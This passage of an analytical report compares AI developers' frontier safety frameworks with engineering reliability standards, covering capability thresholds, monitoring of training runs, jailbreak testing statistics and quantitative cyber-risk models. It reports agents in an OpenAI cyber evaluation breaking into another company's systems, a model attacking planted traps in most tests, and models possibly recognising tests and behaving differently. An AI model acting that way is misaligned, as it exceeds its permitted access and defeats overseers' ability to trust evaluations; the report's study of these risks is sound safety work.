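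Developers could also change the old lists shortly before a launch, whereas a car supplier cannot amend ISO 26262. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Anthropic argued, and may well be right, that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee.

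### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could create new ways.

The level determines when safeguards have to be in place. OpenAI does not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Requiring them that early makes sense because a model that can break into well-defended computers could do so during a test, or if someone stole a copy.

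A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this version, from April 2025, clearer than the previous one, especially on how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the safeguards sections generally give no level of assurance, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. An engineer would probably make the same objection, since "sufficiently minimize" sets the required risk reduction, as a SIL would, but without a number.

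OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company is revising the framework because it needs an approach that covers training as well as release. OpenAI had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

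Under these new rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of being instructed to.

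An engineer would specify both how quickly a safety function must respond (an interlock might have to stop a rotating blade within one second, for example) and how often it may fail to respond at all. OpenAI's rules limit how long staff may take to respond to an alert, but not how many dangerous actions the monitor may miss.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no precautions. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, has CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also has a more exploratory section on models that might undermine human control.

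Each of the main CCLs has a recommended security level on RAND's scale for protecting the model's weights, which are the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model. The recommended level is 2 for a model that gives significant help with weapons, and 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google, at comparable cost.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the CCLs to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks, although the company judged that the model had not reached the CCL. Engineers leave a similar margin when they set an alarm below the pressure that would burst a vessel. They can measure pressure fairly exactly, but nobody knows quite how far a test score is from a dangerous ability.

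If a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google DeepMind develops safeguards and then assesses the residual risk. Its staff write a safety case that considers the likelihood and consequences of misuse and how well the safeguards have performed in testing. An internal governance body has to find the case adequate before general release. This process is closer to ISO 14971 than a test of capability alone is, because it includes an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. But the company has not published a rule for deciding how much residual risk is acceptable.

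The three companies set very different thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, or developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's lower level is progress "substantially" faster than in the past, with no figure given. If AI made a company's research three times as fast, the company could pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's condition for speed.

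### How a capability tier differs from a SIL

| | SIL or ASIL | Capability tier |
|---|---|---|
| What receives the grade | A protective function, such as closing a valve | What a whole model can do in one field |
| Basis for the grade | The risk reduction required, or the severity, exposure and controllability of a hazardous event | Tests and expert judgement of the model's abilities |
| When the company finds out | Before detailed design | During or after training |
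| Permitted failure rate | Yes, for random hardware failures | None |
| Required methods | Tables of methods, stricter at higher levels | Broad types of safeguard, or an argument |
| Who writes the rules | An international committee | Each developer |

Capability tiers are more like ASILs than SILs. A car supplier rates a hazardous event as if the item had no safety mechanisms, and AI developers similarly usually test for dangerous abilities with some or all safeguards switched off.

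But an ASIL also depends on exposure and controllability. An AI model's tier stays the same whether ten vetted researchers or a hundred million people can use it, and whether or not the potential victims can defend themselves. Developers consider these factors when they choose safeguards, but they have no equivalent of the table that converts an exposure rating into an ASIL.

The missing failure rate matters most when a developer relies on several layers of protection. In the reactor example, the engineers could calculate a target for the shut-off function because they had an overall limit and knew how often the alarm failed. An AI developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter, review conversations afterwards and ban suspicious users. Without an overall target, nobody can work out how good each layer has to be.

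A developer willing to make assumptions could use the same method to calculate how reliable its safeguards must be. Suppose a model could help someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. Extending the British limit for industrial sites gives a tolerated frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that size. Suppose also that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get the model's help, and that 1 in 1,000 of those who succeed go on to carry out the attack. The safeguards must then let through no more than one attempt every 100 years, or 1 in 100,000 attempts.

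On IEC 61508's scale for functions in frequent use, one failure in 100 years is about 1.1 failures per million hours, which requires only SIL 1. On the scale for occasional use, 1 failure in 100,000 demands is at the strictest end of SIL 4. The second figure better indicates how hard the task is, because the hourly rate looks modest only when attempts are few. If a million people a year tried, the safeguards could let through only 1 attempt in 100 million.

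All of this assumes that failures occur independently, but with jailbreaks they often don't. A jailbreak is a systematic failure. Someone who finds one that works can publish it, and the next thousand attempts might then all succeed. Anthropic's old lists of controls served a similar purpose to the development methods that IEC 61508 requires, though they were less detailed. Its present policy has neither the failure rate nor the list, so deciding whether protection is sufficient depends entirely on the quality of the argument and on whoever judges it.

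### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This was the first time OpenAI had to apply Critical, its highest level.

Further tests settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

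Experts then tried the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra put together an attack that took effect when someone opened a web page, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model from any developer to receive that rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). (Only OpenAI uses this scale, so the second part of that claim means little.)

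In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. On jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and left traps in the surrounding systems to see whether the models would attack those instead. Sol tried to attack the traps in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

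These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. They don't show that the remaining risk is small enough, because OpenAI did not publish a figure that Astra had to reach. If Astra had refused only 80% of the requests, the framework would not have determined whether OpenAI had to hold it back. A model that lets through 8.5% of requests would be 8,500 times over the limit of 1 in 100,000 in the invented example, so the filters and other layers would have to catch all but 1 in 8,500 of the requests that the model failed to refuse. The jailbreak tests are deliberately difficult, so real attempts would presumably succeed less often, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

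Astra also showed why it is hard to require safeguards during development. A car supplier knows that its steering needs ASIL D before designing the controller, but OpenAI did not learn that Astra might be Critical until training had given it the relevant abilities. OpenAI did act before it was certain. It monitored all use of Astra with tools from 7 August, and it held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. But a developer that waits for test results will always apply the stricter safeguards late. The alternative is to treat each new model as Critical until tests show otherwise.

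OpenAI also slowed down for a reason that did not depend on a capability threshold. That summer it paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved in the break-in. The company used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand its monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends. This looks more like an ordinary engineering decision to stop production after an accident and fix the cause. The company's willingness to pause is encouraging, although outsiders don't know how it decided that the new controls were sufficient.

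### Anthropic's announcement and delay

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 2 November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its most serious threshold, which covers automated AI research. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, on the unusual basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

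The day before, Anthropic had written in a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Counting expected doublings makes sense because by the time faster progress appears in test scores, the research that produced it is already over, so a company that waited for the scores would act too late.

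Conventional measurement also put the models close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%, so it makes little practical difference whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03. An engineer would allow for this uncertainty by acting at a lower figure, and the policy does suggest that adding earlier thresholds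 with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

After meeting the threshold, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy commits it to the measures in the middle column of the table, several of which were already under way, but does not require it to stop training. Some duties tied to the threshold may not apply yet. For example, the policy requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports when they cover a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any current model does.

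On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

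Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Rojas explains that the models already on sale were unaffected and that the delay concerned a more powerful generation that did not exist yet. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

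It is hard to say whether the threshold caused the delay. The two announcements were less than three weeks apart and concerned the same danger, but Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary move to a higher standard. A six-week postponement is a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, so the decision deserves some credit. However, Anthropic did not publish what would count as satisfactory progress by January. With a SIL, the engineers would have a target to work towards, and everyone else would know if they missed it.

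Amodei would like the law to make the connection firmer. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, outlines legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Ortutay reports that the legislation would also block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. A company's tier would then be closer to a required level of protection, if the law or a regulator also specified how much improvement was enough.

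### Twelve frameworks graded against engineering practice

The most detailed comparison of the developers' frameworks is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI. It graded twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who is responsible for the decisions.

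The scores were low, from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had set a numerical risk tolerance, defined a capability level at which it would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but about half of what the researchers were looking for did not exist in any framework.

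The researchers graded documents, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company manages about a third of its risk. A company may do more than it publishes, or less than it promises. Anthropic's delay in November would have earned no credit because no written rule required it. The criteria also come from SaferAI's own view of good risk management, which Campos and colleagues set out, and someone who doubts that numerical tolerances make sense for AI would weight them differently.

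The scores are also out of date for at least one company. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study. It now publishes regular reports on overall risk, which would probably raise its score, but it has given up most of its fixed levels and its unconditional commitment to hold back a model without adequate safeguards, which could lower it. The finding about numerical tolerances is less out of date, since neither Anthropic's new policy nor OpenAI's decision on Astra specified how much risk would be too much.

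## Estimating the risk and testing whether the limit is met

A company that has set a limit and added protection still has to find out how much risk remains. For hardware, engineers can often calculate this from records of how often parts fail. Such records help less with software, and testing can't replace them when the permitted failure rate is very low. AI developers have the same statistical problem, and they also have to allow for models that may behave differently during a test and attackers who change their methods.

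### Where engineers get their probabilities

Engineers estimate most hardware failure rates from equipment already in use. Suppose a chemical company has run 1,000 pressure sensors for five years and 10 have failed dangerously. That is 10 dangerous failures in 5,000 sensor-years, or one per 500 sensor-years. Manufacturers collect similar figures from warranty returns and laboratory tests, and some industries pool their records, as offshore oil companies have done since the 1980s in a database called OREDA. These figures can understate the failure rate, because a rate from a cool, clean factory may be far too low for a hot engine compartment, and warranty returns miss the failures that owners never report.

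Fault trees combine these rates. Suppose the torque sensor in a car's electric steering gives a dangerously wrong reading once in a million hours, and a separate monitor misses 1 such fault in 100. The steering then malfunctions for this reason once in 100 million hours, which is the ASIL D limit for random hardware failures.

The figure of 1 in 100 also needs evidence, which engineers can get through fault injection. They deliberately cause faults, for instance by cutting a wire, freezing a signal or changing a bit in the computer's memory, and count how many the monitor catches. This is much quicker than waiting for sensors to break, but the result covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to inject.

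### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the monitor catches all 300 faults that the engineers inject. It may still miss some in future. If it misses a share *p* of faults, its chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A monitor that misses 1% of faults has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of catching all 300. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that their monitor misses no more than about 1% of faults.

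After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.) The same rule works if *n* is hours of operation. If one failure occurs, the 3 rises to about 4.7, so the engineers need over 50% more testing to support the same claim.

In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) calculated how much failure-free operation each SIL would require for a function in continuous use. The last column shows his figures converted into years for a single unit running day and night.

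| Level | Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

The fleet of a million cars in the earlier example would complete the 300 million hours in one year. But the supplier needs the evidence before it sells the cars, and a test fleet of 1,000 running continuously would take 34 years.

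The rule also assumes that future use will present the same mix of inputs as the test, and that the testers notice every failure. Ladkin shows how easily the first assumption can fail. Some programs have a hidden maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which the normal function stops working. A program's past records may contain no example of this mode, but if a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the program will fail despite its excellent record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but the software soon stopped working as intended after the assessors switched on a jammer.

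This kind of statistics works better for software that returns to the same starting state after each use. A nuclear protection system that does this gives engineers a fresh trial every time. An operating system is affected by what happened earlier, and the exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown has probably never occurred before. Ladkin thinks establishing an operating system's reliability this way is close to infeasible, even with 100 million failure-free hours. A language model that answers single questions is more like the protection system, while an AI agent that works for days and keeps notes is more like the operating system.

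### Why testing can't establish the lowest software failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

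Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed each bug they found and projected the improvement forward. The two NASA researchers tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. For the aircraft system, it would have to fall to about 3 in a million billion. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs tend to appear first, so each remaining bug takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the probability of failure less.

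In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only way to rule this out by testing is another long run without a failure.

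If an observer knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as a mathematical proof, a very simple design or the past success of the development method. Past success helps less than one might expect. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, a similar calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will fall short.

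Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They report that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the main doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and detected every failure. They also deny having set a fixed limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, although others had credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

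Some engineers think that asking for probabilities of software failure encourages self-deception, while others use the difficulty of estimating them to defend existing standards. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, and that those who simply follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini's answer seems the most sensible, which is that if the evidence supports only limited confidence in a flight control system, it is better to know that before anyone flies in it.

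### Ten thousand attacks on a filter

An AI developer can test much faster than an aircraft maker, because it can send a model thousands of prompts at once. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get weapons instructions past a misuse filter, and all of them fail. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If real attackers made a million attempts, as many as 300 could succeed.

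In the earlier invented example, the safeguards could let through no more than 1 attempt in 100,000. To show this, the developer would need 300,000 test attempts with none getting through, or 300 million for the stricter limit of 1 in 100 million.

An automated system could probably make 300,000 attempts, but they would count as separate trials only if they were a fair sample of what real attackers do. If a program just reworded the same 50 ideas, the developer might learn little more than it would from 50 attempts, which would leave an upper bound of 6%. A person or program also has to judge every answer, and if that judge misses half of the successful attacks, the upper bound doubles.

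### What AI developers test

Developers mainly rely on four kinds of evidence, which cover different parts of the path from a model to someone getting hurt.

Capability evaluations give the model a set of tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Cybench, which contains 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards. A high score shows that the model can solve these problems, but not how often criminals would use the model or whether it would get through a well-defended network. Experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised considered benchmarks most useful for showing that an ability exists. They preferred open-ended tests closer to real conditions, such as the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses.

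Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people. One group attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model, and another attempts it with only the internet. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 15 succeed with the model and 10 without it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14. A developer could read this as evidence of no effect, or as a sign that the model more than doubles the success rate. Larger studies give more precise estimates but cost more. Murray and colleagues add that nobody could realistically run such a study on elite state hackers, and that it can cover only models that already exist.

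In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to get round the safeguards. This finds weaknesses well, but Bloomfield and Rushby call it a weak form of assurance. They also object to developers fixing problems mainly by adjusting the model, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. They prefer a separate guard with a job simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Developers do use separate filters and monitors, but many of these are also AI models, which nobody can check as thoroughly as a simple interlock.

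Alignment tests examine what a model does on its own initiative. Developers give it an opportunity to cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions, as OpenAI did with the traps it set for Astra. A model that behaved well in all of 300 such tests could still misbehave in 1% of similar situations. At that rate, a million such situations a day would lead to 10,000 incidents a day.

Even with all four of these kinds of evidence, a developer can't tell how many people will try to misuse the model or how much damage they will do.

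### Where the statistics break down

Ladkin's program with the hidden maintenance mode would fail only occasionally in ordinary use, but he points out that a malicious insider who knew the right combination of inputs could make it fail almost continually. An attacker with a jailbreak is in the same position. The filter's upper bound of 0.03% applies only to the testers' mix of attempts, so it doesn't cover a published jailbreak that thousands of people copy.

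The workshop participants also worried about evaluation awareness, the possibility that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a model might learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. More tests of the same kind would only show more precisely how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

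Another difficulty is that every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 factories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, there will be about one a year, and the industry can learn from it. Now suppose all the factories depend on one AI model, and a single flaw in it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident at every factory in a given year. The average is still one accident a year, but there will probably be none for centuries and then 1,000 at once.

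Layers of protection can fail together, like the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of attacks are unusual, perhaps because they use a rare language. The model's refusal training and a separate filter each miss half of these and catch everything else, so each layer misses 0.5% of all attacks. Then 0.25% of all attacks would get through both layers, a hundred times the 0.0025% that a developer would calculate by assuming independence and multiplying the two miss rates.

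Finally, developers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. If no catastrophe has occurred in the four years since the release of ChatGPT, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year, which is too high to be useful. The bound also assumes that the models of 2022 and 2026 are equally dangerous. Data from before AI will also become less useful for comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become harder to find out how often attackers succeed without AI, because so many will be using AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

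### SaferAI's estimate of ransomware losses

SaferAI has tried to estimate risk despite these problems. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a team from SaferAI and other organisations such as Cisco and RAND, published models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does.

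*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the six steps of the work in full. The researchers choose scenarios, build a model of each, and estimate the yearly damage attackers would cause without significant help from AI. They then choose benchmarks to indicate AI ability, and ask experts how each factor in the model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. Finally, a computer draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a range of possible losses.

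In one scenario, skilled criminal groups use ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, stealing a company's data, encrypting its files and demanding money. The researchers assumed that without AI there are 10 such groups, each making 200 attacks a year. To succeed, an attack must get through nine steps that can fail. For example, they estimated a 60% chance of breaking in, a 50% chance of running the attackers' programs once inside and a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers. Multiplying the chances for all nine steps gives a 6.4% chance of success.

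For the damage, the researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million. The expected yearly loss is therefore

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

The researchers then estimated the loss if the criminals had unrestricted access to the best AI of late 2025. In the simulation, the most likely loss was $103 million a year, but 5% of the results were below $8.8 million and 5% were above $1.75 billion, which is about 200 times the lower figure.

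The first central figure is a product of best guesses, while the second is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whose average is much higher. The $1 million difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much AI added to the losses. When the researchers compared averages, AI increased the losses in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

A second estimate was for an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The most likely loss was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The best scores in late 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, but models such as Astra have since become much better at hacking, so the second estimate is probably closer to the present situation.

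Neither estimate accounts for the model's safeguards or for better defences at the companies under attack. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A developer could use the results of its filter tests for this factor. They left it out because determined attackers could already get round most safeguards.

Suppose a regulator would tolerate losses of $500 million a year from this kind of attack. The most likely estimate for the AI of late 2025 is about a fifth of that, but the upper end is three and a half times the limit, so the model can't establish that the limit is met. Readers can still use it to see how the result depends on its assumptions. For example, someone who thinks there are 50 criminal groups instead of 10 can change that number, which raises the estimated loss without AI to about $510 million.

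### How far to trust the experts

No data directly link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware attacks, so estimates of the risk with AI depend on judgement. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their answers in a workshop, then estimated again. The process took so much effort that it covered only the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses.

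For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. The published ransomware ranges also come from these simulated experts. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger rise in total losses than the AI did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

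Oddly, the simulated experts also estimated that AI reduced the losses from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Their rationale was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers noticed that the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. At least part of the apparent reduction may therefore be an artefact of the method.

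The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however difficult. Some who disagreed with the group appropriately gave wide ranges, but others were confident in estimates far from the consensus.

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, acknowledge that expert judgement is slow, expensive and prone to bias, and that experts struggle without data to calibrate against. They also criticise the common assumption that a model's parameters are independent. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters that might be related. For example, AI that made attacks more likely to succeed would probably also attract more attackers, and a simulation that varied the success rate and the number of attackers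 separately would underestimate the chance of very large losses.

The main argument for using expert judgement is that there is often nothing better. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that many AI risks have no precedent, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses experts to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear experts can check much of their reasoning against component records and well-understood physics.

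Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that others could identify points of disagreement and improve the estimates. Ransomware risk is also relatively easy to estimate, because criminals attack many companies every year and security firms record some of the losses. There is no comparable record of attacks with engineered viruses, so a model of that risk would depend on expert judgement for almost every factor.

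## Accepting the risk that remains: benefits, existing products and competitors

A maker doesn't always have to abandon a product if its estimated risk is still above the limit, or if the limit falls within a wide range of estimates. A medical device may do its patients far more good than harm, and a new train may be no more dangerous than the one it replaces. AI developers also appeal to benefits, and some consider what their competitors release.

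### Reducing the risk before weighing it

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can use benefits to justify an unacceptable risk only after it has tried to reduce that risk. It must follow the order in Guide 51, starting with a safer design or manufacturing process, then protective measures, and finally warnings and training.

An implantable defibrillator, for example, sits under the skin near the collarbone and monitors the heartbeat. If it detects a deadly rhythm, it shocks the heart through a wire called a lead. The lead bends with every heartbeat, about 100,000 times a day, and can crack. A cracked lead may fail to deliver a needed shock, or may produce electrical noise that triggers painful, unnecessary shocks.

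A tougher cable would be a safer design. Software that detects a change in the lead's electrical resistance and sounds an alarm is a protective measure, and instructions on how to insert the lead are information. The tougher cable comes first because it works whether or not anyone hears the alarm or reads the instructions.

AI developers rely heavily on protective measures, such as misuse filters. Leaving material about dangerous viruses out of a model's training data would resemble a safer design. A usage policy that forbids weapons work is like a warning label, but the people it is meant to stop intend to ignore it.

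Strong safety measures can also block some beneficial uses, because the same knowledge helps people make vaccines and weapons. In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic considered extending its filters to every use that might help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons. It worried that this would hold back useful research in the life sciences, and it was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would do enough good to outweigh the harm to society.

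The European rule that device makers must reduce risks "as far as possible" allows for a similar conflict by exempting measures that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. A thicker lead might crack less often but be more likely to pierce the heart, so the maker would not have to use it. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 went further than ALARP by stating that makers could not stop reducing a risk for economic reasons. It also stated that warnings to users did not count as reducing the risk.

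### When the patient takes the risk and gets the benefit

Suppose the defibrillator's maker has decided that no single hazard may kill more than 1 in 10,000 patients over five years. It estimates that the lead will crack in 2% of patients in that time, that the alarm will catch 90% of cracks before they do harm, and that 10% of the remaining cracks will be fatal. The risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 2 deaths per 10,000 patients, twice the limit.

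If the maker can't practicably reduce the risk any further, ISO 14971 allows a benefit-risk analysis of the lead. The figures for the lead are invented, but there is good evidence for the benefit. In a trial of 2,521 people with heart failure, which Gust Bardy and colleagues published in 2005, defibrillators reduced deaths over five years by 7.2 percentage points, or 720 deaths per 10,000 patients. The trial counted deaths from all causes, including any that the device caused, so 720 is already a net figure for the devices in the trial. Two deaths from cracked leads are few in comparison, and the maker could reasonably accept the risk.

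The maker then has to evaluate all the remaining risks together. Suppose there are 30 hazards, such as infection and battery failure, and each kills 2 patients in 10,000. The device would cause 60 deaths per 10,000 patients. It would still be well worth having for people with severe heart failure. But if it prevented only 50 deaths per 10,000 people with a milder condition, it would kill more of them than it saved. Under the standard, the risk would be unacceptable unless the maker improved the device or excluded those patients from its intended use.

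In its guidance on approving high-risk devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells reviewers to consider the type, size, likelihood and duration of the benefits, and the severity, likelihood and duration of the harms. Reviewers also consider how uncertain the evidence is, what other treatments exist and how much risk patients are willing to take.

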